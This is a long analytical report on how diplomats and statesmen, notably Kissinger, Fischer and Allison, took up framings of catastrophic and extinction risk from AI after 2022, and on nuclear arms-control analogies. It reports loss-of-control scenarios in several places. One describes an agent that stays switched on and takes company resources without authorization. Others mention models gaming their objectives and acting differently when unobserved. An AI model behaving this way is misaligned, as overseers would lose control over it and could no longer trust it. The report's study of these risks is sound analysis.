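# How foreign-policy elites came to adopt catastrophic AI risk framings after 2022

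## What the catastrophic framing claims, and how diplomats saw AI before ChatGPT

Before the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) might kill people on a vast scale, or end the human species, came mostly from some AI researchers and philosophers. Over the next four years, diplomats, former ministers and heads of government took it up in essays, at summits and in joint declarations. They had discussed AI well before ChatGPT, but mainly in relation to weapons and war.

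Foreign-policy elites are serving and former diplomats, ministers and heads of government, along with the scholars and commentators who write for them. After 2022, many of them changed how they framed AI. Framing an issue means emphasizing a particular description of the problem, its cause and its remedy. A minister who frames AI as a military technology will look for limits on particular weapons, while one who frames it as a danger to humanity's survival has reason to want limits on AI development itself, including by civilian companies.

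### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of societies. Existential risk is a narrower category, limited to the possibility of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

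AI could cause such harm through misuse, an accident or a loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do damage, for instance by having a model explain the laboratory steps for making a dangerous pathogen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the first intergovernmental AI summit, states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, an AI system might write faulty code into the software that runs a power grid, and a region could lose electricity in midwinter. The damage could be severe, but engineers can switch the system off and repair the grid.

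Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. One example would be a system that copied itself to computers its operators could not reach and kept working after they ordered it to stop. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this, although the systems were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously and telling a test from real use. Their evidence ended in December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel (2026) warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

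Legislators and researchers disagree about how bad things must get before they count as "loss of control". In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research compared existing definitions and found no common one. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, read literally, covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for severity and one for how hard the harm would be to stop. They then proposed three degrees: "deviation" for harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that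 people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for outcomes such as extinction. "Loss of control" in an official text may therefore mean anything from a troublesome software fault to human extinction, and readers can tell which only from the context.

### Where the claim of extinction came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, which means that if the worst happened, intelligent life that began on Earth would die out or permanently lose most of its potential. This excludes most of what historians call disasters, even a conventional world war, which Bostrom classed as endurable because humanity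 could eventually recover.

Nuclear war was part of the argument from the start. Bostrom counted the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared it would ignite the atmosphere. He considered an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union a much greater risk, but did not count a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways humanity might die out suddenly, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He meant that people might build an AI far more capable than the best human minds and give it the wrong goal. In his example, someone asks the AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the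 person who asked.

Bostrom set a low bar for calling something an existential risk. He argued that it was enough for people to be unsure that the disaster would not happen, since they must act on their best estimate at the time. Much of the later disagreement is about this step. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, object that nobody can prove or disprove such futures and that many of the papers make bold claims with little support. They want attention to go to how companies and states are building AI into society now. A defender of Bostrom can reply that governments prepared for nuclear war even though nobody could run an experiment on that either. But those governments already knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, while nobody in 2002 had seen a superintelligent machine.

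AI safety researchers explained how a machine might come to have the wrong goal, which Bostrom's example had not done. They call this problem misalignment, and small cases of it are easy to produce. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, though its trainers thought they were teaching it to fetch the coin. How far such results apply to much more capable systems is still disputed.

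The people who studied these dangers had little to do with the people who studied war and diplomacy. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, describe existential risk studies as a small, fast-growing field, well funded by wealthy individuals and foundations, with little interest in social theory or critical work on security. They credit the international relations scholar Nathan Sears, writing in 2020, with the field's first explicit attempt to define "security" for such risks. Sears used securitization theory, which concerns how speakers persuade an audience that an issue threatens survival and so justifies exceptional measures. Foreign-policy writers had worried about human survival before, especially in the first decades of the nuclear age, but few connected that worry with AI.

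### What diplomats discussed before ChatGPT

In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a good example of the older agenda. The paper examined which military uses of AI states might agree to restrict. It named nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity as areas that already had scholars' attention.

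Each of these subjects had its own literature by then. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and at RAND, an American research organisation, had studied whether AI might upset nuclear deterrence or raise the risk of nuclear war. Campaigners had publicly called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and in 2020 Human Rights Watch published a survey of countries' positions on a ban. Military advantage came up throughout the discussion. CNAS observed that armed forces regarded AI as a "game-changing" technology and might refuse to rule out promising uses.

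CNAS judged the prospects for agreement by two tests, desirability and feasibility. An agreement is desirable if a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value. States gave up blinding lasers, which they could do without, but not nuclear weapons. Feasibility depends on a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, on states' ability to comply and to check on one another, and on how many of them must agree. AI does poorly on nearly all of these criteria. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so a rule of "no AI" would resemble a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization". Checking is also hard, because a missile with sophisticated software can look identical to one without it, and a government could change the software after an inspection. CNAS therefore favoured narrow limits on particular military uses, and suggested that controls on advanced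 chips might make the technology easier to govern later.

The report's closest historical comparison was the effort, from 1868 to the eve of the Second World War, to regulate industrial-age weapons such as poison gas, submarines and aerial bombing. It drew lessons about bargaining and inspection from the nuclear treaties, but did not compare AI itself to nuclear weapons. The main text does not discuss human extinction or AI escaping human control. Where the word "superhuman" occurs, the concern is that people who credit AI with superhuman precision and reliability may fail to notice when a military use of it is dangerous.

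One think-tank report does not show what every foreign ministry thought, but its notes draw on work from Stockholm, the United Nations' disarmament research institute and the American government's commission on AI, which suggests that the agenda was widely shared. The best-known exception was Henry Kissinger, who published an essay on AI and the future of human reason in 2018.

The older agenda also continued after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* made the same case in a national security journal, again about military uses. By the end of that month, two public texts had brought a different danger to politicians' attention.

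### Two public texts of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, was already known to arms control specialists for its 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, went much further. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter combined familiar worries about propaganda and lost jobs with fears of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and of "loss of control of our civilization". It clearly drew on earlier writing about AI safety, since its first footnote lists Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and several papers from the field.

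More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn (2023) reported its launch in Fortune on 29 March, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* later listed 31,810 signatures. Few of the prominent signatories came from foreign policy, though they included Geoffrey Odlum, a retired American diplomat. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that pranksters had added false names before the launch, and that not all the real signatories agreed with everything in the text. No pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected one, and that a "race to the bottom" kept company executives from stopping.

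The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence that the San Francisco non-profit published on 30 May 2023. It calls for reducing the danger of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories on the day. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists.

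The pause letter took its examples of past restraint from biology, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. The May statement listed AI alongside nuclear war, a subject on which diplomats had decades of experience. It did not say how AI might cause extinction or what governments should do, so a politician could repeat it without taking a position on either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) suggested a remedy. It invoked J. Robert Oppenheimer, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

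People with diplomatic careers signed this one. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, had signed by its release, and the center's page also lists Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

### How to tell whether an idea travelled

Politicians began to speak of extinction after scientists did, but that does not prove they got the idea from the scientists. This report uses three grades of evidence to assess whether they did in each of the eight cases that follow, from Kissinger's essays to the leaders' declarations of 2026.

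Copied wording is the strongest evidence of influence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues point out. The phrase is distinctive enough to identify its source. A comparison with nuclear weapons would not be enough on its own, because Bostrom had made one in 2002 and anyone with a career in arms control might think of it unaided. Even exact copying shows only that a text reached the speaker or a speechwriter, not that the speaker believed it or changed any policy because of it.

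A participant's account of how they were persuaded can supply the missing step, for instance when a former minister names the scientist or book that changed their mind. Such accounts are weaker evidence of how ideas spread, because memory is unreliable and people like to appear far-sighted. A signature on an open letter can't replace them, because it shows that the signer agreed with the text but doesn't show who convinced them or when.

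Closeness in time alone is the weakest grade of evidence. On 25 May 2023 the British press reported that the prime minister's office had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time, after Rishi Sunak met leaders of AI companies. Hobson and Corry cite the report as a sign that the concept was entering mainstream politics. The report came two months after the pause letter but five days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so the statement cannot have caused the acknowledgement. The cause might have been the letter, the meeting or ChatGPT itself, which ministers could try on their own phones.

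## Kissinger and Joschka Fischer: AI as a turning point in the history of reason

Henry Kissinger, who negotiated with Moscow over nuclear arsenals as national security adviser and then secretary of state in the 1970s, published his first essay on AI in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote about human reason rather than weapons, asking what would become of it once machines gave answers that nobody could explain. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister from 1998 to 2005, took up a related question in a 2023 newspaper column, which ended with the prospect of people being pushed aside by their own tools.

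### How Kissinger came to the subject

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic, 2018), Kissinger recalled nearly skipping a session on AI at a conference on transatlantic issues three years earlier. He stayed because the start of the talk "held me in my seat". The speaker described a program that had learned the game Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the world's champions. Kissinger wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He then organized informal discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities, which made him more worried.

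In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Kissinger later said that he had been trying to avoid the talk when Eric Schmidt, whom he "didn't know very well", stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and then its executive chairman. TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* (2021) places the encounter at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private annual gathering of Western politicians and executives. Kissinger also gave the year as 2016 in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019).

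The 2015 meeting fits better than the 2016 one, because AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and a speaker that June could hardly have described such a match as still to come. Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting* quotes The Guardian on the 2015 gathering in Austria. Schmidt sat on Bilderberg's steering committee, and a DeepMind vice-president was also due to attend. The newspaper presumed that Google's group would lead the session on AI, in which case Kissinger learned about AI from a company that was building it.

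Schmidt and Kissinger had met years before. *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (Blum, 2026) reports that Schmidt invited Kissinger to Google early in his time as chief executive, and that Kissinger told the staff their company was "a threat to the world's civilization". He explained to TIME that he had not wanted a single company to decide what information people saw. The two worked closely after the Go lecture. Schmidt set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher later joined them. The three men then met every Sunday afternoon for a year to write *The Age of AI* (2021).

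Schmidt also introduced Kissinger to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (2025) takes this from a talk Schmidt gave at the Nixon Library. When Amodei let Kissinger try a model, Kissinger asked it to design a new religion that would spread rapidly. Schmidt believes the detailed reply made Kissinger fully grasp the technology's power for the first time.

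Both participants describe the same route, through the industry and mainly through Schmidt. Their accounts are better evidence than timing alone, though both men had reason to tell a good story. According to the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025), Schmidt said that "none of us were talking about" AI's effect on governance, society and identity until Kissinger took an interest. That may be true of Schmidt's own circle, but Bostrom had already published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

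### Knowledge without understanding

Kissinger's argument starts with the printing press, which spread individual insight and scientific knowledge. These gradually replaced religious faith as the basis of what people believed. In principle, anyone with enough training could follow the reasoning behind a scientific claim and check it. Kissinger thought AI broke this connection between knowing and understanding. His example was AlphaZero, a program that received only the rules of chess and within hours was playing better than any master, in a style nobody had seen before. People could see that its moves won but couldn't explain why.

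Kissinger listed three dangers. First, AI might misread its instructions, as when Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, turned racist. Small deviations of this kind might "cascade into catastrophic departures". Second, AI might change how people think. Go players had used the game to learn about strategy and life, whereas the AI program played only to win. Third, AI might reach the right answer without being able to explain it, and societies might then lose the ability to interpret the world. Kissinger considered this third danger the most important question, though it doesn't involve mass death. He attributed the idea of AI turning on its makers to science fiction.

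Some of Kissinger's technical claims were wrong. He wrote that AI, unlike ordinary automation, "establishes its own objectives", but AlphaGo's engineers gave it the objective of winning. At MIT he marvelled that self-driving cars inch forward at traffic lights without instructions to do so. The Tech pointed out that engineers either program this behaviour or train the car on data from drivers who do it. These mistakes don't undermine the argument about explanation, but they would undermine a claim that machines will one day rule, because that claim assumes machines with aims of their own.

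Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote about AI's authority in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. They wrote that Enlightenment science advanced in steps that others could test and teach, while ChatGPT gives a finished answer with no sources. People already trust computers too readily, a habit known as automation bias, and fluent prose makes it worse. When the three men asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's view of technology, they got one real title, with the wrong date, and convincing inventions. They feared that doctors would stop questioning their software, that the few who control the largest models would gain power, and that people would learn to obey rather than challenge. They cited twentieth-century ideology as a precedent for mass obedience to an authority whose reasoning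 people cannot examine.

People will not necessarily obey an AI system just because nobody can explain it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt described halicin, a promising antibiotic that MIT scientists found by using a neural network to search through 100 million compounds. Kissinger interrupted to say that they did not know why it worked. Patients took aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and doctors trusted it because they could see the results. As long as people can test an answer, they can still reject it. Kissinger's worry is more serious where no such test exists, as when a system advises a president to strike first in a crisis and the president has no way to try the advice out beforehand.

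Competition may also push people to defer to AI. *The Age of AI*, as quoted in The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2021), says that once AI outperforms people at a task, refusing to use it may seem "perverse or even negligent". A hospital might keep the right to overrule its software but never dare to do so.

Kissinger's last book, *Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024), went further. It came out a year after his death and added a new co-author, Craig Mundie, formerly head of research at Microsoft. Its warning of a return to "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", quoted in Publishers Weekly's review (*Genesis*, 2024), repeats the argument of Kissinger's 2018 essay. But the co-authors also wrote that humanity might become extinct. The Washington Times (2024) reports that they would prefer no AI surpassing human intellect to emerge unless its makers have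 properly aligned it with humanity. According to *Book review*, a critique of *Genesis* on the forum LessWrong, they referred to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and insistent writer on the danger of superintelligence. So by the end of his life Kissinger, or his co-authors, had taken in the AI safety literature, which is absent from the 2018 essay.

Their remedy is hard to reconcile with the warning. In passages that Losey quotes, they argued that only AI could manage some of the risks of AI, and hoped that rival states would accept a machine as an impartial third party, as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. Governments would then be trusting a machine whose reasoning they could not follow, which is what Kissinger had feared.

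### Fischer's column

Fischer's *Is AI a Master or Slave?* appeared in September 2023 through Project Syndicate, which supplies columns to newspapers in many countries, and the full English text also ran in The Jordan Times. It begins with geopolitical, climatic and digital crises that have struck at once. Fischer argued that people understand the climate crisis and know the solutions, but that nobody knows where AI will lead. He thought people could in principle still stop AI, but doubted that they would. He expected machines to become indispensable and then "far superior" to humans. People and their tools might then change places, with the machine becoming the subject, which acts, and the human being becoming the object. He drew on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's account of a slave who learns to shape the world through labour and one day frees himself.

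Fischer then returned to the other two crises to explain why people who see the danger of AI will develop it anyway. He argued that they may be unable to survive on a much hotter planet without it, and that no state will want to leave dominance in AI to its rivals. This is the strongest part of the column and draws most on his experience as foreign minister. He concluded that the shift to a civilization dominated by machines might end in "the removal of the human element altogether", and that even if the species survived, it might be completely marginalized.

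It's unclear how far he meant extinction. In the German version, published by the South Tyrolean news site stol.it as *Ist Künstliche Intelligenz Meister oder Sklave?* (2023), he asked whether an artificial civilization would lack "das Humane", which refers to human or humane qualities, not to the species. That version doesn't contain the sentence about the elimination of the species. The site may have shortened the text, or an editor may have added the line in English.

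No known record shows how warnings about AI risk reached Fischer. His column names no scientist, adviser, meeting or book about AI, and ChatGPT is the only system it mentions. The column came out six months after the pause letter and less than four months after the Center for AI Safety's statement, and this timing is the only evidence of influence. Fischer did not need an intermediary for the philosophical half of his argument, since he had attended Theodor Adorno's lectures as a young radical in Frankfurt.

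### What Hegel, Horkheimer and Adorno meant

Hegel's passage comes from *The Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) and concerns how people become conscious of themselves as free. Hegel held that nobody can do this alone, because people are sure of being free only when another free person recognizes them as free. In his story, two people meet, and each wants recognition without giving any. They fight, and each risks death to show that survival is not what matters most. If one dies, the survivor gets no recognition. The fight ends when one gives in out of fear of death and becomes the other's bondsman.

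The lord then enjoys what the bondsman makes. But recognition from someone he treats as an instrument is worth little to him, and he comes to depend on the bondsman's labour. The bondsman, though still a servant, becomes aware of himself as independent. Fear of death has shaken his attachment to everything he took for granted, service has taught him to restrain his desires, and he can see his own mind at work in the objects he shapes.

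Hegel's passage ends without a revolt, and he turns next to the Stoics, who taught that a person could be free in thought even in chains. Later readers added the uprising, especially Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s and saw the slave's struggle as the driving force of history. "Slave" is also a loose translation of Hegel's word *Knecht*, which means a servant or bondsman and also appears in the text on stol.it.

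Fischer called the end of human-centred civilization the "eminently likely climax of the dialectic of enlightenment". The phrase refers to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), which the philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno wrote in American exile, mostly during the war, after fleeing Nazi Germany. They wanted to know why an age of science had sunk into barbarism. They answered that the Enlightenment had tried to free people from fear by mastering nature, but had reduced reason to calculation, which can find the best means to a goal but can't judge whether the goal is worth having. People then applied the same methods of control to one another and to themselves. A "dialectic" here is a development whose own success turns it into its opposite.

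Horkheimer and Adorno illustrated this with Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, while the oarsmen row on with wax in their ears. They quoted Hegel on the lord and the bondsman, and added that the master, who no longer works, regresses. Fischer's two references are therefore connected, but they give him a different account from Kissinger's. Kissinger admired the Enlightenment and feared that AI would end it, while Fischer's closing phrase at least suggests that he saw AI as where the Enlightenment had been heading all along.

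### Whether machines fit the comparison

To be in the position of Hegel's bondsman, a machine would have to fear its own destruction, want recognition from people, and come to know itself through its work. Kissinger's co-authors did not claim that AI meets these conditions. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes *Genesis* as saying that AIs "do not die, feel neither insecurity nor fear". Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-authors had decided not to explore whether AI systems are conscious. A program such as AlphaZero does gain skill through practice, but there is no need to suppose that it also gains self-awareness.

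A machine could escape control without self-consciousness or a fear of death. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (2025), Schmidt imagined a business owner who leaves an AI agent running overnight to improve a supply chain. The agent works out that it must stay switched on to finish the job and that more computing power would help, and by morning it has taken company resources without authorization. Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so an agent could act to preserve itself without feeling the fear that drove Hegel's bondsman. The danger would then come from the agent's goals and its access to other systems, and Hegel's account of self-consciousness would not help explain it.

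The lord's side of the story fits much better and requires only that machines be competent. People who hand over their work may lose the skill to do it, and then the skill to judge whether someone else has done it well. The Wall Street Journal essay likewise warned that critical thinking and writing might atrophy. Machines could marginalize humanity in this way without having any desires.

### Critics, and what the essays leave out

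Boing Boing (2018) called the Atlantic essay "anodyne, poorly argued" and years out of date, and found it interesting only because of who had written it. The blog also mocked Kissinger for expecting robot overlords, which he had not predicted. The Nation made a more substantial case, accusing Kissinger and Schmidt of accepting the claims of AI's promoters as fact and noting that Schmidt still owned about one per cent of Google's stock. It cited Teslas that nearly crashed and the silly answers of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as evidence that AI's great benefits never arrive. That evidence is now badly out of date. By September 2024, as Schmidt observes, models were tackling graduate-level science questions and complex programming tasks.

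The Nation's other objection, that Kissinger and Schmidt hardly considered whether people might decide not to build machines that think for them if they are so dangerous, has held up better. Library Journal's review of *Genesis* likewise says the book presents AI as unstoppable without arguing this persuasively. Fischer did give a reason why AI could not be stopped, the rivalry between states, but rivals have given up weapons they could do without, such as blinding lasers.

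The essays also give little detail on how a catastrophe would happen or how likely it is. In 2018 Kissinger went no further than saying that slight deviations "could, over time" turn catastrophic. Fischer moved in a few sentences from machines that surpass people to a world without people, and he gave no estimate to support the phrase "eminently likely." The LessWrong reviewer found *Genesis* "frustratingly abstract and vague" and could not tell whether the book treats extinction as worse than the end of democracy.

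Two years after Kissinger's death, Schmidt explained some of how the danger could arise. He wrote that training models to reason step by step can also teach them to game their objectives, and that researchers have documented models that behave differently when cues suggest nobody is watching. Agents can carry out plans as well as make them. And when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, it gives up control over how others use it. These details answer the charge of vagueness well, though Schmidt gave no probabilities either and disclosed that he had invested in Anthropic.

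The essays also had the merit of addressing people who would never read a technical paper. The LessWrong reviewer disliked *Genesis* but expected Kissinger's reputation to make some political and military leaders take the risks more seriously. One who did was Reiss (2025), a former head of policy planning at the State Department, who finished the book wondering whether the months before August 1914 had felt like this.

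Their policy advice was modest by comparison. In a 2018 essay, Kissinger proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national vision. Congress created a commission on AI that year, chaired by Schmidt, but it dealt with national security, and there is no evidence that the essay influenced its creation. In 2023 Kissinger and his co-authors preferred "strong cultural norms" to legal enforcement. *Genesis* recommended developing AI in keeping with humanity's "moral convictions", which Publishers Weekly called "a vague cop-out". Fischer made no recommendations. Kissinger's most concrete proposal came in October 2023, when *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with the political scientist Graham Allison, called for talks between Washington and Beijing.

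## Kissinger and Graham Allison: AI compared with nuclear weapons

Kissinger and Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs on 13 October 2023, about six weeks before Kissinger died. Allison, of Harvard, had sat on the advisory boards of American defence secretaries for more than thirty years and had written a bestselling book about the Cuban missile crisis. They argued that AI could lead to catastrophe if governments left it unconstrained, that the nuclear age offered the best guidance on what to do, and that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping should discuss the matter in person within weeks.

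### The warning of November 2022

Kissinger had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons for at least a year. On 16 November 2022, he told a forum at Washington National Cathedral that AI was the new frontier of arms control. If the leading powers found no way to limit it, he said, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". The columnist David Ignatius reported the remark in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the forum, so the chatbot can't have prompted the remark.

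Kissinger mainly feared war. He mentioned fighter planes that could already fight without human intervention, and said that nuclear weapons, though destructive, could not detect a danger and launch themselves. He imagined Biden telling Xi that their decisions could destroy the world, that neither could gain a one-sided advantage, and that they should therefore agree not to fight a high-tech war. Each side would then set up a small institution to inform its leader about the dangers and keep in touch with its counterpart.

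Much of the 2023 proposal had appeared earlier, but *The Path to AI Arms Control* describes more dangers. It raises the possibility that small groups could use AI to make viruses as deadly as a great power's weapons. It also mentions machines that set their own objectives, which "some experts" thought likely within five years.

Kissinger and Allison wrote that they had explored the subject for "the last two years" with "a group of technology leaders at the forefront ...", which dates the start of the discussions to about the autumn of 2021. They named nobody, though Schmidt had also spoken at the cathedral. They knew nuclear strategy from their own careers, but by this account they relied on people who were building AI to learn what it might do.

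### What they took from nuclear history

Their first lesson concerned the Baruch plan. As the Second World War ended, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, suggested sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain. A committee under Dean Acheson developed this into a plan for a United Nations authority that would be the only owner of atomic weapons. Every country would give up building them and making the material for them. In 1946 President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations to negotiate the plan, and the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it outright. Three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

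Kissinger and Allison concluded that great powers will not subordinate their sovereignty to a world body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, cites another explanation for the plan's failure, that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If so, the plan failed at least partly because it was unequal, and an AI agreement that froze one country's lead would fail for the same reason, whether or not it created a world authority.

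The second lesson was mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which each side keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. In 1962 American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even if President Kennedy struck first and succeeded. Once neither side could win a war, both had reason to limit weapons that might tempt one of them to start one. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two countries agreed to limit missile defences, because a country that could shoot down the enemy's retaliation could strike first and survive.

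AI has no obvious equivalent to nuclear retaliation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that some nuclear treaties rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly. A government that believes it can win permanently therefore has little reason to stop racing.

A better precedent is the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which Kissinger and Allison mention only in passing. The superpowers agreed to it in 1963 to protect their own citizens from radioactive fallout, which drifted across borders no matter who had set off the bomb. AI that escaped human control would be dangerous in the same way, since China would not be safe from an American accident. Scientists could measure fallout, but Allison, writing in 2024 after a workshop of former officials and business leaders, conceded that "no one knows" how likely the extreme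 risks from AI are, or what to do about them. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he counts both AI-assisted bioweapons and machines that threaten human survival among these risks.

Their third lesson was non-proliferation, meaning efforts to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Allison explains that each superpower would have liked to be the only one with nuclear weapons but preferred one nuclear rival to many, so the two worked together to keep others from getting them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, more than 180 countries have renounced nuclear weapons. Kennedy had expected 25 or 30 nuclear states by the 1970s, but today there are nine. Each superpower also wanted the other to keep its arsenal under secure control. The Americans developed electronic locks that stopped anyone from using a warhead without the president's codes, and it was in their interest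 for the Soviets to have something similar.

This lesson fits AI best. Washington and Beijing can both want to keep a model that can design viruses away from terrorists without agreeing on anything else. But software is much easier to copy than a warhead, which weakens the comparison. The treaty also came 23 years after Hiroshima, and Hatz cites the argument that it became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

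### Three differences

Kissinger and Allison did not think nuclear policy could simply be repeated for AI. They wrote that history is "not a cookbook" and listed three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. Kissinger and Allison expected these companies, which compete fiercely, to give too little weight to national interests when deciding which risks to take. In 2024 Allison called nationalizing them "sheer fantasy" and doubted that, without a major catastrophe first, Washington would limit AI any better than it had limited social media. That would also be a problem for his own proposal, because a president who could not restrain American companies could hardly promise Xi that they would show restraint.

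AI is also digital. Inspectors could count missiles, but advances in AI happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and its use is hard to observe. A finished model is easy to hide because it fits on a few disks, but training the best models takes buildings full of chips, which are much easier to observe. Kissinger and Allison partly acknowledged this when they wrote that only two countries had the "mass computing capacity" to do such training.

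Finally, Kissinger and Allison argued that AI moves too fast for long negotiations. Nuclear arms control took decades, and they wanted limits on AI before states had built it into their security. That urgency is hard to reconcile with their account of nuclear history, in which rivals learned restraint slowly and after several scares. Their solution was to start with a conversation between two presidents, which needed no treaty.

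### No pause, but an agency

*The Path to AI Arms Control* dismisses three proposals current in 2023: the six-month pause, which Kissinger and Allison attributed to Elon Musk; Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI; and the psychologist Gary Marcus's idea of putting AI under a global governmental body. They argued that each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

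The objection is weak against the pause, because a government that imposes a moratorium on companies in its own territory is exercising its sovereignty. The obstacle is fear that the other side will carry on. Even on that point, the historical claim needs care, because President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for Moscow, while Kissinger was his national security adviser. But the United States had already developed those weapons and had nuclear ones to fall back on, so the case does not refute the claim.

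They proposed instead that the president and Congress first appoint a commission of former leaders from politics, business, the armed forces and intelligence to draft mandatory safeguards. Companies would have to test new models for extreme risks before releasing them. Biden and Xi would meet privately, and each would explain how he saw the dangers and how he was keeping his country's companies from exporting them. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round. The group would be modelled on Track II diplomacy, which consists of unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states. Formal negotiations would follow, and eventually "an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency" (IAEA).

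Biden and Xi did meet in San Francisco that November, and unofficial talks also took place. The summit produced only an agreement to hold more dialogue on AI, which McNamara (2024) calls "nebulous" in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. A year later the two presidents agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. That was a real commitment, but it belongs to the older agenda of AI in weapons. Only timing connects either outcome with the Foreign Affairs article.

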